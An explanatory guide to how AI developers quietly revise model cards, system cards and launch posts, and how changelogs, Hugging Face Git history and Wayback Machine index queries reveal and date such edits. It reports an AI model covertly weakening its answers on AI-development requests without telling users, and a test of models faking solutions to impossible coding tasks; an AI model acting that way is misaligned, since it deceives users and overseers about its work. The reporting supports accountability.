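# How AI labs revise model cards and announcements after publication, and how archived snapshots show what changed

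## What model cards and launch posts are, and what counts as a quiet revision

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Developers of the most capable models now tend to publish a longer form, the system card, which also covers the model's safeguards and the safety tests that informed its release. Developers publish both on their websites, along with launch posts, which announce new models, and safety policies, which set out what the developer will test and which safeguards it will apply.

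The developer can change any of these texts after publication. For example, OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and later changed several of the benchmark scores in it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Some developers log their changes. Other changes become known only because a web archive stored a dated copy of the page, called a snapshot, or a reader happened to save a copy.

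### From two pages to three hundred

Researchers based mostly at Google proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They objected that developers were releasing models for use in hiring, medicine and policing with almost no information about how well they worked, or for whom. People discovered the faults after release. Joy Buolamwini, for example, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The proposed card was one to two pages long and had nine sections, from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats.

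Mitchell and colleagues expected cards to change. One of their two sample cards compared the first and fifth versions of a program that rates comments for toxicity. The fifth did better on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which the first had handled badly. They concluded that developers should update the card with each new release of the model. Yet their template has a line for the model's date and version but none for the card's. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards.

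System cards came a few years later. At Meta, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed them in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) because a product seldom consists of a single model. The company's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), gave the example of an image classifier that might flag harmful content in one product and help recommend posts in another, a difference that a card for the classifier alone would miss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a system card as an appendix, covering the model's limitations and risky capabilities along with OpenAI's monitoring, policies and work with outside experts.

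The documents have grown longer since then. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows these releases, reported that the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that OpenAI's GPT-5 card has forty pages and the Claude Opus 4.7 card more than two hundred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, has 319. Few readers would notice one changed sentence in a document that long without an earlier copy and software to compare the two.

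### How the documents differ

A developer writes a launch post mainly for customers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported output up to 30% faster than before, a price of $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that developers bill by), and results such as formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The post also has a safety section, but the supporting detail belongs in the system card.

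A developer's safety policy sets rules for itself in advance, and a system card reports how a particular model measured up to them. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic must publish a risk analysis whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. In the Mythos 5 card, the company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, citing version 3.3 of the policy. In a footnote, it explains that another threshold differs from its counterpart in version 2.2. A card's finding can therefore depend on the wording of the policy, and a reader who checks an old card against a new policy may be judging the model by a test that the developer did not apply.

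Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models together, while a system card covers one new model and what it changes. A developer may issue an addendum, a separate document that supplements a card without changing its text. Anthropic issued one for Claude Opus 4.1, referring readers to the earlier card for its testing approach and noting that Anthropic's usage policy and terms of service, not the card, govern what customers may do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a short safety overview that points to the full system card.

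All this makes it easy for documents to become inconsistent with each other, because a developer that corrects a figure in one place has to remember to correct it in several others. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five leading models plus 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels.

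### Who relies on the text, and on which day

Customers use cards to choose between models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding cards to models on Hugging Face had a moderate effect on downloads. Launch scores also matter commercially. Forlini notes that topping the benchmark rankings helps a company win customers and sometimes hire engineers.

Researchers study model cards as data. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian laboratory Simula compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that Anthropic had reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Because this conclusion is about wording and emphasis, a few edits to the card's summary could make it no longer apply. Free Systems' *Model Cards* lets readers compare 28 cards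 from nine developers.

Governments also cite model cards. In a report on AI disclosures, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) contrasted Meta's card for LLaMA, which broke down the training data by source, with its card for LLaMA 2, which mentioned only a "new mix of data". If Meta had later added the missing detail without a note, anyone checking NTIA's citation would have found a card that seemed to contradict the report.

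The wording on release day matters especially because the developer's decision to release the model rests on the same evidence. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI calls the evaluations in its system cards "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. The first published card is therefore the closest thing the public has to a record of what the developer knew, or was prepared to say, when it released the model. A later version may well be more accurate, but it is a worse guide to the release decision.

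Press coverage appears just as early. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a card that said, in one paragraph, that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Researchers and developers were protesting within hours, and by the next day the company had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz (2026), an independent commentator, published a section-by-section reading of that model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* two days after its release. A correction made three weeks later reaches only the people who reopen the file, probably a much smaller group.

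### Why a web address does not fix a text

When a reader opens a web address, the server returns whatever the publisher keeps there at that moment. The publisher can change the contents without changing the address. The version that the address shows today is called the live page.

Sometimes the publisher edits the page itself. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a page that summarizes the company's models. A copy marked as last updated on June 3, 2025 presents Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while a copy dated October 2, 2026 presents Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). The change is reasonable because the page is meant to stay current, but a 2025 footnote that gives only the address now leads to a different model. OpenAI also publishes the GPT-6 Astra system card as web pages, so it can edit the card's text in the same way.

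A publisher can change which PDF a link leads to by uploading a new file under the old name, or by leaving the old file in place and redirecting readers to another. Anthropic's short address for the Fable 5 card redirects, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party documentation page whose maintainers keep their own copy of the file. A link that a journalist made on June 9 can therefore lead to a file that Anthropic finished on June 25.

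### Five kinds of change

Developers revise these documents for different reasons, and the reason affects what a reader should conclude. Suppose a developer has published a card for an invented model named Heron.

| Kind of change | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Correction of an error | The developer changes Heron's coding score from 71% to 17%, because an employee had swapped the digits. |
| Addition of new results | Three weeks after launch, the developer adds test results for Portuguese and leaves everything else alone. |
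| Restatement of an old score under a new method | The developer gives Heron more time on the same coding test and replaces 17% with 24%. |
| Rewording of a claim or commitment | "Outside experts will test Heron before release" becomes "We aim to involve outside experts". |
| Withdrawal | The developer deletes the section on election misinformation. |

A correction replaces text that was wrong when it was published, whereas after a restatement both the old and new figures can be right, each for its own test conditions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects the exact version of the model, the time and computing power allowed, the grading method, and the harness, which is the software and tools around the model during the test. Corrections and restatements look identical on the live page, where a new number has replaced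 the old one. Readers can tell them apart only through an explanation from the developer or a close reading of the methods section.

Additions are the least worrying, though a developer that adds only flattering results still changes readers' overall impression. Rewording is harder to assess because there is no number to check. In the Heron example, the change from "will" to "aim to" turns a promise into an intention. After a withdrawal, the live page may give no sign that anything was removed.

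A revision can be both a withdrawal and a correction. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic removed a quotation because the words had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

### Changing the document and changing the model

A developer can also change the model without updating the document. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update, meaning a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. The developer might retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, or adjust a filter that blocks certain requests. The model's name can stay the same. Over nineteen months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made ten documented releases under "deepseek-chat", the name customers used to request the model. Abraham and Bucknall found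 that none of the nine developers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one described in its safety documents.

Old copies of a card can show that its text changed, but finding out whether the model changed requires other evidence. Mamirov and colleagues observe that major updates to a model rarely lead to an update of its documentation, so an unchanged card doesn't prove that the model stayed the same.

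Sometimes a lab changes a product and its description together, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said on June 10 that it would make the hidden restriction visible, and it published the revised card on June 11. The revised card described the new safeguard, but Anthropic kept its discussion of the old one in the chapter on the model's welfare and marked it as such. Anthropic had changed the product and then updated the description to match, but someone who compared only the two texts might think it had softened an embarrassing description.

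### Two tests for a quiet revision

A revision counts as quiet if it changes the meaning of a published document and there is no notice of the change on or beside the document.

The first is whether the meaning changes, so that someone who reads the new text would believe something different about the model, the tests or the developer's commitments from someone who read the old one. In the June 11 revision of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic replaced "behaviour" with "behavior", which doesn't change the meaning. On June 25 it changed the level of alignment risk in the executive summary (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's or users' intentions) from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. This added only one word but clearly changed the meaning. Meta had warned in 2022 that adding or deleting a single word could invalidate a technical explanation.

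The second test is whether someone who reads only the current document would learn of the change. Anthropic listed both edits in a changelog, a dated list of changes, on the card's second page, so neither was quiet. Disclosing a change in a social media post or a reply to a reporter does not meet this test, because that reader would not see it.

A date is useful, but a bare "last updated" line fails the second test because the reader cannot tell whether the edit repaired a link or rewrote a commitment. Meta suggested time stamps for its system cards, and the template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has lines for the card's version, release date and last update. The sample card in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) goes further, with a version history that gives the type of each change, a summary and the parts affected.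 Chen similarly asks companies that revise a benchmark score to report what changed about the assessment.

Both tests apply regardless of motive. A developer that fixes an honest mistake in a safety score without telling anyone has made a quiet revision. Abandoning a safety commitment doesn't count as one if the developer explains the change at the top of the page.

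## First step: check what the developer itself says it changed

Some developers keep a record of their revisions, which takes only a few minutes to read and is sometimes all a reader needs. Even a poor record usually gives a date, and often a section number, which helps the reader decide which older copy to look for and which page to compare. Anthropic prints a changelog near the front of its system cards, OpenAI mostly publishes new documents and occasionally adds a dated note to an existing one, and Google gives little more than a date.

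The date on the cover doesn't reliably identify the version. Anthropic revised the Claude Fable 5 card on June 11 and June 25, 2026, but left June 9 on the cover. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still has "Published April 23, 2026" at the top, above a note about changes on April 24. Citations should include the date of the last logged change, because otherwise two people could cite "the June 9 card" and mean different texts.

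### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic lists the oldest changelog entries first, and seems to add a changelog only after it revises a card. A copy of the Claude Fable 5.1 card from its release day, September 1, 2026, has no changelog between the cover and the executive summary. So if a copy has no changelog, either Anthropic has not revised the card or the copy predates the first revision.

The most useful entries give both the old and the new wording. On June 3, 2026, six days after the date on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic logged a single correction. In a section on tests where several AI agents work together, it had changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Readers can reconstruct the original sentence from this entry without the original file. No score changed, but the correction affects how to read the scores, since a system with unlimited tokens has an advantage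 over one that must stop at a million. Anthropic also gave both values when it corrected a score in the Claude Opus 4.6 card from 70.7% to 70.6%.

Bigger errors need more explanation. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic originally stated that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set. On November 24, 2025, the day it released the model, Anthropic logged a correction, explaining that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. In the same entry, it reported replacing a figure that showed scores on the public test set with one that shows scores on a semi-private set, as reported by the ARC Foundation, which runs the benchmark.

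Anthropic didn't explain how these two changes are connected. If it had trained the model on public test questions, the original figure probably included credit for puzzles the model had already seen. The new figure avoids this problem, because Anthropic states that it did not train on the semi-private set. Anthropic also writes in the entry that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, though it had just explained that the old figure used the public one. It presumably means the numbers in the text, or those in the corrected card, but we would need the original file to confirm this.

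Developers can also list substantive changes among trivial ones. On December 5, eleven days after release, Anthropic logged six more edits to the Opus 4.5 card. One removed a doubled "of", and another added a paragraph stating that Anthropic had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is a safety claim because a model rewarded or punished for its written reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

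A third edit that day changed "Claude Opus 4's ability" to "Claude Opus 4.5's ability". Anthropic labeled it a typo, and it probably was one, but the sentence is in the section on an internal staff survey. Anthropic relied partly on that survey in judging that Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. None of the 18 participants thought it could. For a few days, the section had the wrong model name where the name mattered, so even changelog entries labeled as typos are worth reading.

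### What the entries leave out

Other entries are too brief to be of much use. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic recorded on July 16, 2025 that it had "Added footnote 28", without explaining what the footnote was about or why it was needed, though readers can look it up. The next entry, from September 2, is about wrong results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic refers readers to footnote 29 without giving the old or new numbers in the entry.

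The test matters for safety because it measures how often the model fakes a solution to a coding job instead of admitting that it is stuck. Anthropic uses jobs that look like real requests but that nobody could complete, for instance because a necessary piece of software is missing. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 had already given the correct numbers on August 5. So for four weeks two of Anthropic's documents gave different numbers for the same test, and the older one had no notice of the error. To its credit, Anthropic mentions the August date in the entry, which makes the delay easy to see. The delay is a good reason to check a developer's later documents even when the changelog in the first one seems complete.

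Deletions leave even less of a record. On April 8, 2026, Anthropic removed the misattributed quotation from Section 7.9 of the Claude Mythos Preview card. It logged the section and the reason but not the words, so anyone who wants to read the quotation has to find the April 7 file. That day Anthropic also corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies the welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of the group's own report. It didn't log which findings changed, so readers need the April 7 file for that too. Changes to an outside evaluator's findings deserve a fuller record, because readers value those findings for their independence from the developer.

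The changelog for Claude Fable 5 is the longest, and it has a more serious gap. In the June 11 entry, Anthropic explained that its safeguards on frontier AI development now passed requests to an Opus model, but didn't mention that the original safeguards were hidden from users. Anthropic had written that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" in the original paragraph, which a reader had pasted into a discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum. Someone who read only the changelog would know that the safeguards had changed and which sections to check, but probably not why the change was news.

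Changelogs can contain mistakes. On June 25, Anthropic corrected its description of BenchCAD, one of the benchmarks in the Fable 5 card. The original text described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests. The published scores stayed the same. The changelog entry puts the corrected text in Section 8.15.4, but the card's table of contents lists BenchCAD under Section 8.16.4. A reader who checked only the section named in the changelog might conclude that nothing had changed.

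Anthropic's correction of "low" alignment risk to "very low", made on the same date, is easier to check. A third party copied Anthropic (2026) between the two June revisions, and that copy describes the risk as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the body. This mismatch supports Anthropic's explanation for the change.

The correction also affects comparisons with later cards. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic said it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who compared the June 9 summary with the September one would find "low" in both and miss that Anthropic had become more worried. Anthropic states its previous assessment in the new card, so readers don't have to reconstruct it.

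### Whether the old file survives

A changelog is much more useful if the reader can also open the previous version. Anthropic doesn't make this easy, because its list of system cards has one entry per model, not one per version. In May 2025, Willison could find no landing page for the new Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 card, only a direct link to the PDF.

An old file may stay on the server after Anthropic publishes its replacement. The revised *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a separate document from the system card, has a changelog dated April 10. The original file, without the changelog, has its own address, so the revised file did not overwrite it. Both have April 7 on the cover. The file names are long codes, so a reader can't guess the address of an older version and needs to find an old link to it.

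Anthropic logged one of the changes between those two files as a clarification of a passage about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers had attacked one key component of Anthropic's monitoring system, not the whole system. The new wording therefore narrows the safety claim, since the components that nobody attacked may have undiscovered weaknesses. Readers can compare the two files to judge how misleading the first wording was.

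A system card can also preserve the old text of another document. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic prints two versions of a threshold from its Responsible Scaling Policy side by side. Version 3.1 covered AI systems able to "significantly help threat actors" make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3 covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic considers the change a clarification and believes its arguments that past models did not meet the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

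The difference mattered more for the next model. Twelve days later, in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded with some hesitation that it fell short of the new threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the old wording. The model might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which also depended on how destructive the weapons could be. Because Anthropic printed the two texts together, readers didn't have to search for an old copy of the policy to ask whether the new wording changed the result.

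### OpenAI's updates and addenda

OpenAI uses the word "update" both for new documents and for edits to existing ones. *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 11, 2025, is a separate document about a newer model family, GPT-5.2. In it, OpenAI describes its approach to safety as largely the same as in its GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. The note in the GPT-5.5 card records an edit to the card itself. Only an edit means that an earlier version of the same document existed.

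OpenAI continued to publish separate documents in 2026. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), subtitled "October 2026 update", has its own publication date, PDF and sections on training and safety tests. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, is about another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Someone looking for corrections to the Astra card might reasonably open this addendum first, but it is effectively a card for a different product.

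This approach helps anyone tracing the record because the earlier card can stay unchanged, but that means its errors can remain as well. Anthropic's wrong figures for the Impossible Tasks test stayed in the main card for four weeks, while the correct ones were in an addendum that readers of the main card had no particular reason to open.

In a one-sentence note in the GPT-5.5 card's introduction, OpenAI states that it updated the card on April 24, 2026, a day after publication, to add information about safeguards for the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. The revision doesn't count as quiet, because anyone who reads the introduction will learn about it. But OpenAI doesn't name the sections it changed or mark the new passages, and readers can't tell whether it changed anything else that day. Readers do learn that an April 23 version existed, which gives them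 a window of about a day in which to look for a copy.

OpenAI may be moving toward fuller records. The contents list in the PDF of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, begins with the safety overview. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, the list of sections begins with a page titled "Change log". A reader can start with that page and check whether OpenAI itemizes its edits there or only gives dates.

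### Three copies of one card

An OpenAI card can exist in three places: an announcement page on its main website, a web version on its Deployment Safety Hub, and a PDF. These don't necessarily change together. The main-site page for the o3 and o4-mini card is dated April 16, 2025, but it now links to the hub for the card itself (OpenAI, 2025), so a reader who follows an old citation to that page is directed to the hub's current text.

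Readers can quickly test whether the copies agree. They can compare the date on the PDF with the publication date on the hub, then search both copies for the update note and for a phrase from the passage it describes. Finally, they can check a few numbers from the part of the card that matters for their purpose. If the note is in the web version but not in the PDF, the PDF may well be the earlier text, so it is worth saving before OpenAI replaces it.

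Even a single copy of a model card can contain inconsistent figures. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives the average length of the model's answers on one health test as 3,818 characters in a table and 3,893 in the paragraph below. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions. It could be left over from a revision that changed only one of the figures, or it could have been there from the start. Only an earlier copy could show which.

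Web pages also change in ways unrelated to the card. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' web pages, logged a change to the GPT-5.5 page on August 11, 2026. It reported that OpenAI had only replaced one recommended article under "Keep reading", and that the last substantive update was still the one from April 24 (ConductAtlas, 2026). A tracker's short summary is weaker evidence than the two versions of the page, but it can save a reader from investigating a change like this.

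In May 2025, OpenAI started a separate Safety Evaluations Hub to report safety results on an ongoing basis. System cards mostly describe a model at launch, but OpenAI can replace the hub's results as models and tests change. A score copied from the hub is therefore of little use as evidence without the date it was copied.

### Old models' scores in new cards

Developers also revise old results by publishing new scores for earlier models in a later card, leaving the original card unchanged. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so they "may vary slightly" from the figures at launch. The GPT-5.4 scores in one of its tables may therefore come from a slightly different version of the model than the one OpenAI tested for the original card.

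Scoring methods change as well. HealthBench is a test of how well models answer questions about health. OpenAI had noticed that longer answers tend to score better even when the extra length doesn't help anyone, so in the GPT-5.5 card it began to adjust for length. On the main version of the test, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points:

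adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.1, for example, scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters. It loses 2.99 × 2,222 / 500, or about 13.3 points, which leaves 50.9. The adjustment changes the order of the models:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
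| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. The new model, GPT-5.5, trails it by 5.8 points before the adjustment and leads it by 5.6 afterwards. OpenAI's reason for the adjustment is sensible, and the raw scores are in the same table, so readers can see its effect. But OpenAI had also switched to an updated implementation of the test and recomputed the earlier models' scores with it. To measure the effect of that change, readers have to go back to the cards OpenAI published when it released those models.

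Anthropic's Opus 4.1 addendum restates a result in a similar way. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of requests that clearly broke its usage policy. In August, it reported 97.27% for the same model. The two scores aren't directly comparable because Anthropic had changed the test. For the August test, it covered more policy areas, replaced some of the prompts, and used only English instead of several languages.

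Whether Claude Opus 4.1 looks safer than Opus 4 depends on which Opus 4 score is the baseline. Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% in August, 1.49 percentage points above Opus 4's August score, a gap well outside the margins of error. But it is only 0.33 points above Opus 4's May score, and those margins overlap. The August comparison is fairer because it uses the same test for both models. The May score is still the right one for showing what Anthropic had told the public when it released Opus 4.

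A developer may also drop a test from later cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explains that it removed two image tests because it now measures those harms elsewhere, and that it stopped using two evaluations of how well its models' reasoning can be monitored until it could improve them. Without such explanations, readers couldn't tell whether a row was missing from a table because of routine maintenance or an unwelcome result.

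### Google and xAI

Google states in its Gemini model cards that they "may be updated", for example with new evaluation results, and gives the date of the latest version. It doesn't list what it changed, so any update that changes a card's meaning would count as a quiet revision.

xAI, the developer of Grok, also gives a "last updated" date without a list of changes. It did put the date in the file name of its Grok 4 card as well: August 20, 2025, about six weeks after the model's release. A dated file name is a small help, because a developer that follows this practice will give a revised file a new name instead of overwriting the old one. But it doesn't oblige xAI to keep the older file online.

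### Cards with a complete history

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the best records. Their developers usually publish them on Hugging Face, where the model card is a text file named README in the same folder as the model. Hugging Face stores these folders with Git, which programmers use to track changes. Each time the owner saves a change, Git records it as a commit, with a date, an author, a short message and the exact lines added or removed.

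A reader can see a card's history on Hugging Face by opening the model's page, choosing "Files and versions", and selecting the README file and then its history. Clicking on a commit shows the old and new lines together. Meta publishes its Llama cards on Hugging Face and also keeps versions of them on GitHub, another Git-based site, so a reader can compare the two histories.

Unlike a changelog in a PDF, Git history also records changes to the model itself, because the card and the model's files are in the same folder. Readers can see whether the owner replaced the model, and whether this happened before or after the card changed. Outsiders usually cannot check this for a model available only through the developer's servers. If Mamirov and colleagues are right that major updates to a model rarely lead to new documentation, some histories should show that the owner replaced the model's files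 without updating the card.

The commit history can leave out changes and the reasons for them, though. Commit messages often say just "Update README.md", which doesn't explain the change. If a card displays a chart from another website, Git tracks the link but not the picture, so someone could replace the chart without creating a commit. The owner can also delete the whole folder, or merge all its commits into one, which erases the intermediate versions. If an old model's history contains only a single recent commit, that is a reason to look for copies elsewhere.

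The table below compares these practices. "Old version" means the text before a revision, and "reason" means an explanation of why the developer made the change.

| Record | Dated notice | Itemized changes | Old version still public | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic system cards and risk reports | Yes, once Anthropic has logged a revision | Yes, though some entries omit the old or new text | Sometimes, at a separate address that is hard to find | For some entries |
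| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card | Yes, one sentence | No, only the subject of the addition | No link to it | Only that OpenAI was adding information |
| OpenAI and Anthropic addenda | Yes, the addendum's own date | No, the addendum is a new text | Yes, unless the developer also edits the original card | Usually a new model |
| Google's Gemini cards | Date only | No | No link to it | No |
| xAI's Grok 4 card | Date only | No | No link to it | No |
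| Cards on Hugging Face, including Meta's | Yes, for every commit | Yes, line by line | Yes, unless the owner erases the history | Only if the owner writes one |

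## Second step: find the earlier versions in web archives and elsewhere

If the developer hasn't published the old wording, the reader needs an older copy of the document. The reader can start with the Wayback Machine, the nonprofit Internet Archive's public collection of more than a trillion web pages. Anyone can enter a web address there and see a calendar of the days the archive stored a copy. The calendar is enough to see roughly how a page used to look, but dating a changed sentence in a system card takes more care, and it helps to know how the archive makes its copies.

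### How a page gets into the archive

Most captures start with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and follows their links to find more. Boston College Law Library warns that a crawler can miss pages that no other page links to, and that site owners may forbid crawling. People can also request a capture by pasting a page's address into a form called Save Page Now.

Either way, the archive's software requests the page much as a browser would, and the developer's server sends back a status code and usually some content. Code 200 means the server delivered the page, 404 means it found no such page, and most codes beginning with 3 mean it redirected the visitor to another address. The archive stores this response, with the time, in a large container file called a WARC, and adds a line to an index so that its software can find the response again. The Library of Congress' *CDX Internet Archive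 Index File* describes what this line contains, including the address, the time, the status code and the position of the response inside the WARC.

When someone requests an old page, replay software looks it up in the index, fetches the stored response and displays it. It rewrites the links to lead to other archived pages and puts a navigation panel around the content. Each image is captured separately, at its own time, so a replayed page can combine parts from different days. This is one of several faults to rule out before relying on a snapshot.

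A snapshot shows what the server sent to one visitor at one moment, and the developer could have changed the page an hour later. If a new capture is identical to an earlier one, the archive may store a pointer to the earlier copy instead of a second copy. The pointer is still good evidence that the same content was online at the later time.

### Reading the timestamp

The address of a snapshot contains the time of capture. For an invented developer's card, it might look like this:

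`web.archive.org/web/20260903013000/heron.example/card`

The 14 digits give the year, month, day, hour, minute and second, so the archive made this copy at 01:30:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on September 3, 2026. At a San Francisco lab, seven hours behind UTC in summer, it was still 6:30 p.m. on September 2. A reader who forgets the time difference might think that a page marked "last updated September 2" had gone unchanged overnight, when the developer could have edited it minutes before the capture.

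When the archive has no copy from the requested time, it offers the nearest one. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* gives an example in which a request for January 1, 2006 returns a snapshot from 06:43:48 that day. For a page that the archive rarely visits, the nearest copy could be months away. A request for a model card as of its release date may therefore return a copy from after the first revision, so it helps to check the digits in the returned address, which give the date and time of the copy.

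Adding `id_` directly after the timestamp in the snapshot's URL returns the page as the archive received it, without the rewritten links or the navigation panel. This is the better copy to save for comparison.

### Listing every capture

The calendar can leave captures out. At Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service for institutions, it shows only one capture per hour by default. That could matter on a release day, when a developer may publish a card and correct it within hours. The full list is in the index, which anyone can query by typing an address into a browser:

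`web.archive.org/cdx/search/cdx?url=heron.example/card&from=20260301&to=20260430`

This asks for all captures of the Heron card in March and April 2026. As Preserve Public Health Data's *Downloading from the Internet Archive* explains, partial dates work too, so `from=2026` is enough to start at the beginning of that year. The server replies with plain text, one line per capture, made up of these fields:

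| Field | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| urlkey | The address, rearranged so that related pages sort together | example,heron)/card |
| timestamp | The time of capture in UTC | 20260303181500 |
| original | The address that the crawler requested | heron.example/card |
| mimetype | The type of file | text/html for a page, application/pdf for a PDF |
| statuscode | The server's response code | 200 |
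| digest | A hash of the content | 32 letters and digits |
| length | The size of the stored record in bytes | 43776 |

The digest is the most useful field for finding revisions. It is a hash, a short code computed from the content, which in practice changes if any part of the content changes. Two captures with the same digest have the same content, so there is no need to open both. Different digests show only that something on the page changed, which might be a menu link. The length is less helpful because it measures the stored record, which is tiny for a capture stored as a pointer, however long the page was.

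Adding `&collapse=digest` to the query removes each capture that is identical to the one before it. Security Force Monitor's *Not all snapshots are created equal* (2018) describes doing this for a page about army zones on the website of SEDENA, Mexico's defense ministry. Collapsing cut the list from 57 captures to 31 and saved the researchers about an hour. Only 12 of the 31 had useful content, because the rest were copies of server errors. Adding `&filter=statuscode:200` removes most of these error captures.

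Collapsing only compares neighboring lines, so if a developer changes a page and then changes it back, the original digest appears again further down the list. A more serious drawback is that collapsing keeps only the first capture in each run of identical ones. This hides the last capture of the old text, which a reader needs to date a change.

The archive's search ignores capitalization and treats addresses with and without "www" as the same, according to *wayback Documentation* (2026), the manual for a Python program that queries the archive. But it doesn't connect different addresses that lead to the same document, so the reader has to search separately for each copy of an OpenAI card.

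An empty or short list is weak evidence that no more captures exist. According to the manual, the server scans only a limited amount of data for each query and then stops, as though it had reached the end. Repeating the search over several shorter date ranges can return captures that the first query missed.

### Dating a change

Suppose the old text was last seen at time t1 and the new text was first seen at time t2. The developer made the change after t1 and no later than t2:

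t1 < time of change ≤ t2

The archive can't narrow this further. In the example below, the developer of Heron changed its promise about outside experts from "will test" to "aim to involve". The archive has five captures of the page, and the letters stand for their digests.

| Capture | Time (UTC) | Status code | Digest | What the page contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 3, 18:15 | 200 | A | "will test" |
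| 2 | March 9, 02:40 | 200 | A | "will test" |
| 3 | March 14, 11:05 | 503 | B | An error message |
| 4 | March 20, 07:30 | 200 | C | "aim to involve" |
| 5 | April 2, 16:00 | 200 | D | "aim to involve" |

The old sentence last appears in capture 2 and the new one first appears in capture 4, so the developer changed it between 02:40 on March 9 and 07:30 on March 20, a window of 11 days, 4 hours and 50 minutes. Capture 3 contains only an error message, so it doesn't narrow the window. Capture 5 has the new sentence too, but its digest is different from capture 4's, so the developer must have changed something else on the page.

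March 20 is the date of the first capture that shows the softened promise, but the developer may have made the change earlier. The difference matters if Heron came out on March 12. These five captures don't show whether the developer softened the promise before release, when it could still have arranged the testing, or afterwards, when it knew whether the testing had happened.

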